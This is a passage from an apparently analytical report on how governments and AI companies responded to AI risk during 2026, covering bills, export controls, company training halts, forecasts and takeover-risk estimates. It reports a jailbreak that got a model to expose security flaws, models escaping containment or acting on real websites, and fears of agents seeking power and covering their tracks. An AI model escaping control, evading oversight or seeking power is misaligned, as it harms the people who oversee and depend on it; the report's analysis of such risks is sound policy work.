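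Later in June, the White House imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and both went offline. *AI #173*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, explains that Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. When the officials called Amodei, he said why he saw no need to shut the model down, and they complained that he wasn't taking the matter seriously.

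The jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to "fix this code". When a model finds a security flaw to repair, it also shows the user what to attack. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could not remove this ability without making Fable worse at programming, and pointed out that older models could easily find the same flaws. Both models were still offline a week later. By early September Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.1, so the controls evidently did not stop the company from developing new models. But they showed that the government could use its existing powers to take a leading model away from users almost at once.

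Congress was slower. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had questioned the danger in 2024, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer called it the most serious AI safety bill yet but doubted that it would advance. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that this was much narrower than the ten-year ban the Senate had rejected in 2025. Several safety groups still opposed the draft, and one complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House Democrats also didn't want to give Republicans a success just before the midterm elections.

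Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill on 23 July, as Rep. Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's duties would grow with the size of the company. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each such model when it releases it, and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
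- A company that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and undergo an independent audit every year.
- With more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, it would have to retain a licensed outside assessor, who could see its records at any time.

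An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

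This would be a real power to stop training, and unlike the June order it would cover models that a company keeps to itself. But the assessor would accept a company's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so an assessor who expects AI to cure most diseases might accept a great deal of risk. The government could raise the computing threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it, so the law could miss a dangerous model trained with less computing. Officials would have 180 days to write the main rules, and states could not add new duties on the same subjects.

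By early June Illinois had already passed SB 315, under which outside auditors check whether AI companies follow their own safety plans. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's SB 53 and a similar law in New York. Such laws bind the leading companies but don't limit how fast they can train new models. New York's legislature also passed a one-year moratorium on data centres in early June, but it needed the governor's signature to take effect.

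The European Union had stronger powers. From 2 August the European Commission could fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and could order a model off the European market. These powers are much weaker against a model that a company has not released. The Commission had appointed a scientific panel of 60 people, including Yoshua Bengio, to help with enforcement. The EU was also planning to triple its data-centre capacity to depend less on American and Asian companies.

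Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The pause applied only to OpenAI, which could have ended it at any time. Ten days after the announcement, the company began training its next, much more powerful model.

### September and October

Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" (Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), as well as any system capable of planning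 and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on advanced AI would stop until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

This bill would make companies stop until the government was satisfied, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let them continue until somebody found an imminent danger. The ban is the stronger protection if AI can become dangerous before anyone notices. But the models of late 2026 already match skilled people at a broad range of tasks, so companies and officials would immediately have to argue about whether the bill's definition made products on sale illegal. The bill would also make it American policy to seek agreements with other countries against superintelligence, without which those countries could go on building it.

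When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, some employees of AI companies endorsed it under their own names, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Associated Press's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Trump had already rejected a slowdown. He told reporters in mid-September that the country could have guardrails but that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix recounts. His remarks changed no rule, but a president can veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto.

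Some members of Congress still wanted to act immediately. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). But it was competing with dozens of others (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026), and Congress was about to leave for the election campaign. Eight days after Coxon resigned, Everett and Gold reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone. By 28 September, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a "relatively toothless" one on the electricity costs of AI (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026).

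State governors could act without waiting for Congress. On 18 September, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, ordered California's agencies to speed up work on a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Four days later, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI. The Associated Press noted that both were possible presidential candidates for 2028.

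The companies' own restrictions went further than anything Congress did. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the rules the company had adopted. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection and uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must write a safety case, which is an argument from evidence that a model is safe. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

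OpenAI therefore imposed on itself, for 12 days, the kind of halt that most campaigners wanted a government to require. Its new rules apply inside the company, where a law like SB 53 barely regulates how researchers run a training job. But OpenAI chose the length of the halt and can rewrite the rules. Anthropic also restricted itself in October, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

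It is legally harder for companies to slow down together than alone. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. In its story on the lawsuit, the Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both have a point, since OpenAI could stop its own training without asking anyone, but rivals who want a common limit have to talk to each other.

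Even a weak case may make company lawyers cautious, because people who win a private antitrust suit can collect three times their losses. When the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance. A law that set the limit would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a statute instead of making an agreement with each other. By the time OpenAI's customers sued it for wanting to slow down, Florida's attorney general had already sued it, in June, over the harm done in its "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race".

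### The elections and the plans for 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. This figure is not directly comparable with the 6 per cent who put AI among their two most important issues in June, because a voter can call many things a major factor and the exit poll question combined AI with data centres. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) observes that AI was rarely the main issue on the campaign trail. The issue may have helped some Democrats, but it probably did not decide who controls Congress.

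Investors expected the result to matter. Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote.

AI quickly became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate's new majority. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He proposed a select committee on AI and said the Senate should consider banning recursive self-improvement (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen answered with a plan to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make them legally liable for the risks they create (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Neither letter is binding, but a ban that had seemed a fringe demand was now among the ideas proposed to the next majority leader.

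Hickok and Rotenberg warned that the Senate had missed such a chance before. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, took AI seriously and sought support from both parties, but held much of the discussion behind closed doors. They called this a "consequential mistake".

Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, which would still fall short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster and the 67 needed to override a veto. Every bill that has not passed also lapses when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the superintelligence ban would have to reintroduce them. In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how best to act quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

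On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September, but he indicated that international principles should come first. A G20 statement is not a treaty, so compliance with the compact would be voluntary.

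Burnham could use the G20 to bring together the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Since 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of public chatbots, mainly to control what the chatbots say. Its best-documented step of mid-2026 was to extend trade-secret protection to data and algorithms. Neither measure limits how capable a model may become. China's progress remains Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down.

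### Why data centres came first

Voters imposed limits on data centres on the day they elected the new Congress. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Many of the measures can stop a company from building a data centre, but by then no company had faced a comparable limit on its plans to train a model.

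Opponents can stop a data centre more easily than the training of a more powerful model, partly because a data centre needs permission. A company that wants to build one usually needs land-use approval, a power connection and often a tax break, and opponents can stop or shrink the project by blocking any one of these. Training a model requires no such approval, so campaigners who want to stop it have to get a new law past everyone with the power to block it.

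Local officials also had tools ready to use. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, suspended tax breaks for data centres, which required no new kind of regulation. In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary agreed to halve the site of a proposed data centre after lawmakers told him to cut it by 75 per cent. Anyone could check on a map whether he had done it. To enforce a limit on superintelligence, an official would first have to define superintelligence, then get inside the laboratory and test for it.

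Residents also knew what they stood to lose. Someone who fears a higher electricity bill can attend one council meeting and hope to see a result within months, while someone who fears extinction has no obvious local official to complain to. Both can vote against the same building without agreeing about AI.

But anger about data centres has been much less effective at higher levels of government. Trade unions, whose members build data centres, helped to defeat bills in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. In March, Sanders introduced a bill for a national moratorium on data centre construction. It was referred to a Senate committee the same day, and Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed no further action as of June. The same cause had succeeded in towns, which suggests that the number of people who had to agree mattered at least as much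 as the issue.

The local victories do little to prevent loss of control of AI if companies build elsewhere. But if enough places refuse, computing will become scarcer and more expensive, which could slow AI development even if no one intended that. Sanders's moratorium would deliberately link the two causes by stopping data center construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the draft text published by Sen. Sanders's office, begins with experts' warnings of catastrophe.

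### How much the shift in opinion caused

Most of the year's binding measures were under way before expressed opinion changed in September. In 2024 the European Union had set the date its fines would begin, Illinois passed its law in the spring, and residents were fighting data centres by the start of the year. The White House issued an executive order in June because officials were worried about hacking, and public fear of extinction played little visible part. The order came two months after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, and three senior officials had to revive it against the opposition of David Sacks, a Trump ally who favours rapid AI development.

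The summer's incidents explain more of these decisions than Coxon's resignation does. OpenAI's halt in September followed a failure inside the company, which might have stopped even if Coxon had said nothing, though carrying on would have been awkward just after its chief executive had welcomed a slower pace. The Hugging Face breach strengthened the case for the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors had already drafted. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and one of them, Erin Houchin, cited the escape as a reason to pass it. Senator Sanders announced his proposed ban five days before Coxon resigned, and his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justified it mainly by citing AI systems that had escaped their developers' control.

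Newsom's order is more likely to have resulted from the September warnings. He signed it ten days after Coxon's posts, when possible presidential candidates were hurrying to show that they took AI seriously. But the order sped up a law California already had, which fits John Kingdon's finding that sudden attention mostly helps proposals already prepared. The warnings probably also influenced the Senate Democrats' plans and Burnham's proposal, although more than 100 British parliamentarians had already signed ControlAI's statement by February.

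The antitrust suit is the only legal action that would almost certainly not exist without the public statements, because the plaintiffs complained about the statements themselves. The statements had helped company leaders see that their rivals also wanted to slow down, and the plaintiffs used them as evidence.

| Action in 2026 | Whom it binds | When it takes effect | Could it slow or stop dangerous development? | Did the shift in opinion cause it? |
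|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on testing, 2 June | Nobody | Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme | No | No |
| Great American AI Act draft, 4 June, and FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Large AI developers, if it passes | Not passed; lapses on 3 January 2027 | Yes, through emergency orders | Very little |
| New York data-centre moratorium, early June | Builders in the state, once the governor signs | For one year | Hardly | No, local anger did |
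| Export controls on two Claude models, June | Anthropic | At once, for at least a week | It stopped people using the models, but not the development of new ones | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large AI developers | Enacted by October | Only if audits change what companies do | No |
| EU power to fine model makers | Companies that offer models in the EU | 2 August | Somewhat, mostly after release | No |
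| OpenAI's pause of some training, August | OpenAI, by its own choice | For two weeks | Briefly and in part | Mostly incidents |
| Sanders and Casar's superintelligence ban | Everyone in the United States, if it passes | Not passed; lapses on 3 January 2027 | Yes | Partly, but mostly incidents |
| Trump's rejection of a slowdown, September | Nobody, though he can veto bills | While he is president | No, it makes a law harder to pass | It was a reply to the shift |
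| Newsom's order, 18 September | California's state agencies | At once | Indirectly | Probably |
| Antitrust suit, 18 September | Nobody, unless the plaintiffs win | Depends on the court | No, it could discourage a joint slowdown | Yes |
| OpenAI's halt and new rules | OpenAI, by its own choice | Halt from 20 September to 1 October; the rules continue | Yes, while the halt lasted | Mostly an incident |
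| Local data-centre votes, 3 November | Builders in those places | Varies | Only by making computing scarcer | Very little |
| Senate Democrats' plans, November | Nobody | January 2027 at the earliest | Only if they become law | Probably in part |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | Nobody | Britain will seek it in 2027 | Only if governments act on it | Probably in part |

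## Whether the shift comes too late: the argument, its arithmetic and the replies

Few of the measures that governments and companies took in 2026 could have stopped a dangerous AI system, and those few were either voluntary or had not passed Congress. Stronger measures may follow, but whether they come in time depends on how long they take and how soon a catastrophe could happen. Nobody knows either, but rough estimates of both are enough to show what the disagreement is about.

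### The response lag and the time to danger

The response lag, the time from a shift in opinion to a measure that works in practice, has four parts. The people with the power to act have to agree on a measure. They then have to enact it, which for a law means getting it past every veto point. Officials have to put it into force by writing rules, hiring staff and giving companies time to comply. Finally, someone has to verify that companies are complying, because a limit that a company can secretly break gives little protection. If L is the whole lag and T is the time until people can no longer prevent the catastrophe, the response is in time only if

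L = (time to agree) + (time to enact) + (time to put into force) + (time to verify) < T.

If several countries could each build the dangerous system, all of them have to complete these steps, and everyone is at risk until the slowest has finished. Countries can save time by working in parallel, but a government may refuse to start until it sees the others commit, and then the delays add up.

The FRONTIER Act suggests how long domestic regulation might lag behind a shift in opinion. If the new Congress passed it by early July 2027, which would be quick, the 180 days for writing the main rules would end in January 2028. The first annual audits might finish around the end of 2028, about two years after December 2026. An agreement that also bound China would probably take longer. The three treaties that followed earlier alarms took six to 15 years to enter into force, so three years would be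 fast for a new one.

The other side of the inequality is harder to estimate, because forecasters mean different things by "timelines". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) separates the time until AI has a particular ability, until it takes over AI research, until the point of no return, until AI is visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. A law has to work before the point of no return, which people might pass without noticing. Most published forecasts are for abilities, since those are easier to define.

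### Forecasts of the time left

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI going from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They meant AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

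Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated in several ways. The simple methods mostly gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all rely on METR's estimate or on what the companies report about themselves.

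The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Less than three months later, they inferred a speed-up from AI that even their most aggressive model had given a chance of under 4 per cent. Their newer forecasts may also prove wrong, in either direction.

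A second piece of evidence is OpenAI's own record of its pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

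In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for a less alarming explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research and computing power all at once. If so, the line should flatten again once the company has caught up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of AI capability show no matching break, which METR thought might be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The loss data are good evidence that OpenAI progressed quickly in 2026, but weaker evidence about 2027.

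In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target is not a neutral forecast, because OpenAI has investors to impress. But OpenAI had also aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month it said it had done so.

Other people who follow AI closely expect slower progress. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects superintelligence by 2030. His *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) discusses a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress he describes. Patel agrees that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive than their test scores suggest.

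The researcher Ege Erdil expects still slower progress. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports that Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo puts it at over 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that the difference between their estimates mattered less than it might seem, because even a 20 per cent chance within about two years makes a plan necessary.

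### Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano's forecast is more useful for judging whether a response is late, because it concerns losing control of AI rather than AI gaining a particular ability. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, and later led AI safety at the American government's AI Safety Institute. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026.

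Christiano began with automated AI research. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to do all of its research within 18 months, and he thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, each improvement would increase the number and quality of the AI researchers working on the next one. He called the evidence very uncertain, but thought this feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Six months of it could then bring more progress in algorithms than the whole field had made since 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

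Companies train AI agents to maximize reward, and Christiano feared that this could lead the agents to seek power, cover their tracks and undermine human control. He wrote that recent incidents suggested this risk was more than theoretical. If companies built superintelligence without a more robust alignment method, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and most people could die as a result.

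Two months later Christiano was more worried. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) lists what had changed his mind, including METR's estimate and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk of a takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and gave superintelligence about a one in three chance over the same year if development did not slow. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports an estimate of nearly 50 per cent over three years if the laboratories take no proactive steps. His 15 per cent estimate from September did not have that condition, so the two figures don't show that his estimate more than tripled.

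At a lecture in Toronto he gave another figure, a chance of perhaps 20 per cent that misaligned AI would prevent people from going about their normal lives within a year. This includes collateral damage from a failed takeover (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*).

Many people distrust such numbers. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected to a similar estimate by Evan Hubinger. Gold argued that nobody has observed AI causing an extinction and no field has a record of predicting one, yet the public takes the estimate for an expert's measurement. The objection seems right, and Christiano himself described his numbers as a way of stating a subjective belief. His numbers can still help to compare an early response with a late one, because that comparison depends mostly on how the risk is spread over time.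 The result would be the same if he had said 1.3 and 5 per cent.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that superhuman AI has the same chance of arriving in every month in which it has not yet arrived. If the odds reach even after m months, the chance that a measure with a lag of L months beats it is

P(T > L) = 2^(−L/m).

The middle of the AI Futures Project's range is an even chance before 2028. That leaves about 13 months from early December 2026, or roughly a 5 per cent chance each month. The table compares this forecast with one that gives an even chance within ten years.

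| Lag | What might take that long | In time, if even odds come in 13 months | In time, if even odds come in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | An emergency order, or a law that Congress hurries through | 73% | 97% |
| 24 months | A federal law, its rules and the first audits | 28% | 87% |
| 36 months | A fast international agreement | 15% | 81% |

A law that takes two years would probably come too late on the short forecast but probably in time on the long one. People who disagree about whether governments can act in time may therefore agree completely about how governments behave. Switching between the two forecasts changes the law's chance of coming in time by 59 percentage points, about the same as the 58-point difference between an emergency order and a treaty on the short forecast.

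The lag is uncertain too, which slightly improves the chance of success. Under the short forecast, a response with a lag of exactly 21 months has a 33 per cent chance of coming in time. If the lag is equally likely to be six months or 36, the average is still 21 months, but the chance rises to 44 per cent, because the shorter lag raises it by more than the longer lag lowers it.

The formula uses the same chance of arrival for every month, but the chance probably rises over time, since the AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up its own development. If the even-odds date stayed the same, a rising chance would make the six-month measure safer than the table shows and the 36-month measure less safe. The formula also leaves out how the two sides of the inequality affect each other. A frightening advance may hurry politicians, and a partial measure, such as a company pause, may buy time for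 a complete one.

Above all, the arrival of superhuman AI is not in itself a catastrophe. The system might be well aligned, or people might keep control of it long enough to pass a law. The point of no return could also come before the milestone in the table, for example if a thief got hold of a slightly weaker model. The 28 per cent is therefore the chance that a measure taking two years is in place before AI reaches the milestone, not the chance that humanity survives.

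Christiano's September figures avoid this problem because they estimate the risk of the catastrophe itself. He put 4 percentage points of risk in the first year and 11 in the second and third combined. A fully effective measure that began after exactly one year would miss the first 4 points but remove the other 11, nearly three-quarters of the total. If the 11 points are spread evenly, a measure that began after two years would remove 5.5. On these figures, there is no date after which acting becomes pointless, and each month of delay adds between a third and a half of a percentage point of risk.

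These are upper limits, because no real measure is fully effective. A takeover in month 14 may also depend on a system that a company built in month 11, and a law in month 12 might not undo that. The November figures make delay look more harmful. On the path where laboratories take no precautions, Christiano put the one-year risk at significantly more than 10 per cent and the three-year risk near 50. A measure after one year could then remove fewer than 40 of the 50 points, which would still be most of the risk unless half or more of it falls in the first year.

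### Danger out of public view

People usually have to see something before a cascade starts among the public. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release these models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

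Withholding a dangerous model protects people outside the company, but it also means voters and legislators judge AI by older systems. Automated research could continue inside the laboratories while their products looked much the same. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Christiano doubted that the companies' own risk assessment was mature enough for them to notice in time that things were going wrong, and outsiders would know even less.

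Some of this information does become public, as the Axios story shows. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures even though they help its competitors, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But these disclosures are voluntary, and a company could stop making them just when the figures became most alarming.

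A better reply is that the people who can see the hidden models are also the people who can stop them. Christiano told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, though he admitted that few people share his view. A preference cascade among several thousand employees could therefore matter more than one among 200 million voters. A company can agree on a halt, order it and carry it out within days, as OpenAI did in September. Verification is the remaining part of the lag, since outsiders have to take the company's word that it has stopped. Rivals are also not bound to follow.

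### Whether a warning shot would help

Some people who fear AI hope for a disaster bad enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive. They reason that a disaster can move governments to act when warnings have not. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, after years of warnings had led to nothing like it.

A disaster serious enough to change people's minds but not irreversible may never come. A system planning to take over has good reason to do nothing alarming until it is confident of winning. Less capable systems will have accidents, but if progress is fast, there may be only a few months when AI can do terrible damage but not yet irreversible damage.

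People may also take the wrong lesson from smaller incidents. Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach, and Nathan Lambert found it partly reassuring. After ten more incidents like that, the public might see escaped AI as a nuisance that security teams clean up, like computer viruses. Yudkowsky had predicted in his essay on fire alarms that people would explain away each new sign.

Even a disaster that everyone takes seriously can have the wrong effect. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, frightened Americans demanded more rockets and scientists. Within two years Congress had more than tripled the budget of the National Science Foundation. An American president who blamed an AI disaster on China might well tell the laboratories to go faster.

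Christiano thinks the warnings have already come. Gibbs (2026) quotes him in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* as saying that recent months had brought roughly what one would expect "shortly before something really bad would happen". The summer's incidents did shift some people's views, including Amodei's. Politicians may also need less persuading than they did over CFCs or thalidomide, because a loss of control would kill them and their families too. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had seen one explode, although they responded by building them.

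Some invented numbers show why waiting for a disaster is a poor plan. On the short forecast, a 24-month law has a 28 per cent chance of being in time. Suppose there is an even chance of a warning shot nine months from now, which would let a government act within three more months. That 12-month response would have a 53 per cent chance of being in time. Campaigners who only wait for the warning shot therefore succeed about 26 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they ignored it and pressed for the ordinary law. If they press for the law and are also ready to use a warning shot, they succeed 40 per cent of the time. The three-month figure assumes that somebody has already drafted the measure.

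### Rivals, thieves and chips

A company that slows down alone may only let a competitor overtake it, and Trump says the same about the United States and China. Christiano thinks weak security makes this problem much worse. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic and could have taken most of their work on algorithms. If a company built a superhuman system and then stopped to check that it was safe, a foreign government could steal the model, or the method for making it, and carry on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up Christiano's advice as pausing frontier algorithmic progress until both security and alignment are ready.

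Fixing security would take months, possibly six to 12. That time should be counted in the response lag, because slowing down without the fix would be riskier. On the short forecast, adding six months lowers the figure for a 24-month measure from 28 per cent to 20.

The most hopeful fact about rivalry is that few companies have to cooperate, because only a handful can train a leading model. Those companies depend on even fewer suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. The American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments could slow the growth of computing power almost everywhere by restricting these suppliers, without having to inspect AI laboratories.

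This would work slowly, though. Chips that companies have already installed would keep running, and China is developing its own. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than additional computing to the recent growth in AI's abilities. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so restricting chips would have some effect, but it is better suited to a danger several years away than to one in 2027.

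### Slow laws and short attention

In his January 2026 Transformer article *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Shakeel Hashim argued against relying on legislation. Amodei had written that powerful AI might be one or two years away, and had proposed starting with transparency laws, which would produce the evidence politicians needed to write stricter ones. Hashim replied that California had passed its light transparency law, SB 53, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and asked why anyone should expect binding rules in less than one. Amodei's plan also involves two consecutive delays, since work on the stricter laws would begin only after the transparency laws had produced results.

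Three years is the right figure if the lag is counted from ChatGPT's release, but hardly any legislators wanted such a law then. SB 53 became law about nine months after Scott Wiener introduced it. In the model, a lag of 34 months beats the short forecast 16 per cent of the time, and a lag of nine months beats it 62 per cent of the time. Most of the delay came before there was enough agreement to pass anything, and a preference cascade can shorten that part. It does much less to shorten the time officials need to write rules or learn to inspect a laboratory.

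Governments can also save time by using powers they already have. The export controls of June 2026 took two Claude models offline almost at once. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report on their most powerful models. A president might try to stretch such a law to stop a training run, and the run would probably be over before the courts ruled on whether that was legal. But these powers save only the time needed to enact a law. The president must still be willing to use them, and in September Trump had just rejected a slowdown.

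Fading attention is a danger mainly for the later stages. In Downs's cycle, enthusiasm cools once people learn what a solution would require, and companies will know exactly when officials are writing the detailed rules, while most voters will not. AI may be unusual because it keeps producing news. Warnings about climate change are the same every year, but a new AI model can do something in March that no model could do in January. Ten weeks after Coxon resigned, the contest to lead Senate Democrats was partly about AI, so politicians at least had not lost interest.

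### The danger of acting too fast

A government can also act in time but choose the wrong measure. The scare over Alar is one example, and the Patriot Act shows how officials can use a month of public fear to get powers they already wanted. Amodei favored starting with transparency because he thought overly prescriptive rules could turn into "safety theater".

The FRONTIER Act already has a problem of this kind. Its reporting duty starts at 10²⁶ operations, but Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer. Congress could rush through this bill, one of its most serious drafts, and still have a reporting rule that misses many of the leading models.

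Polls already showed a growing divide between the parties, which is a different risk. A law that one party passes alone may not outlast that party's majority, and Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it. To prevent a catastrophe, a limit has to start before the danger and remain until someone has solved the underlying problem. Christiano thought no current approach to alignment had a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, so the limit may have to remain for a long time.

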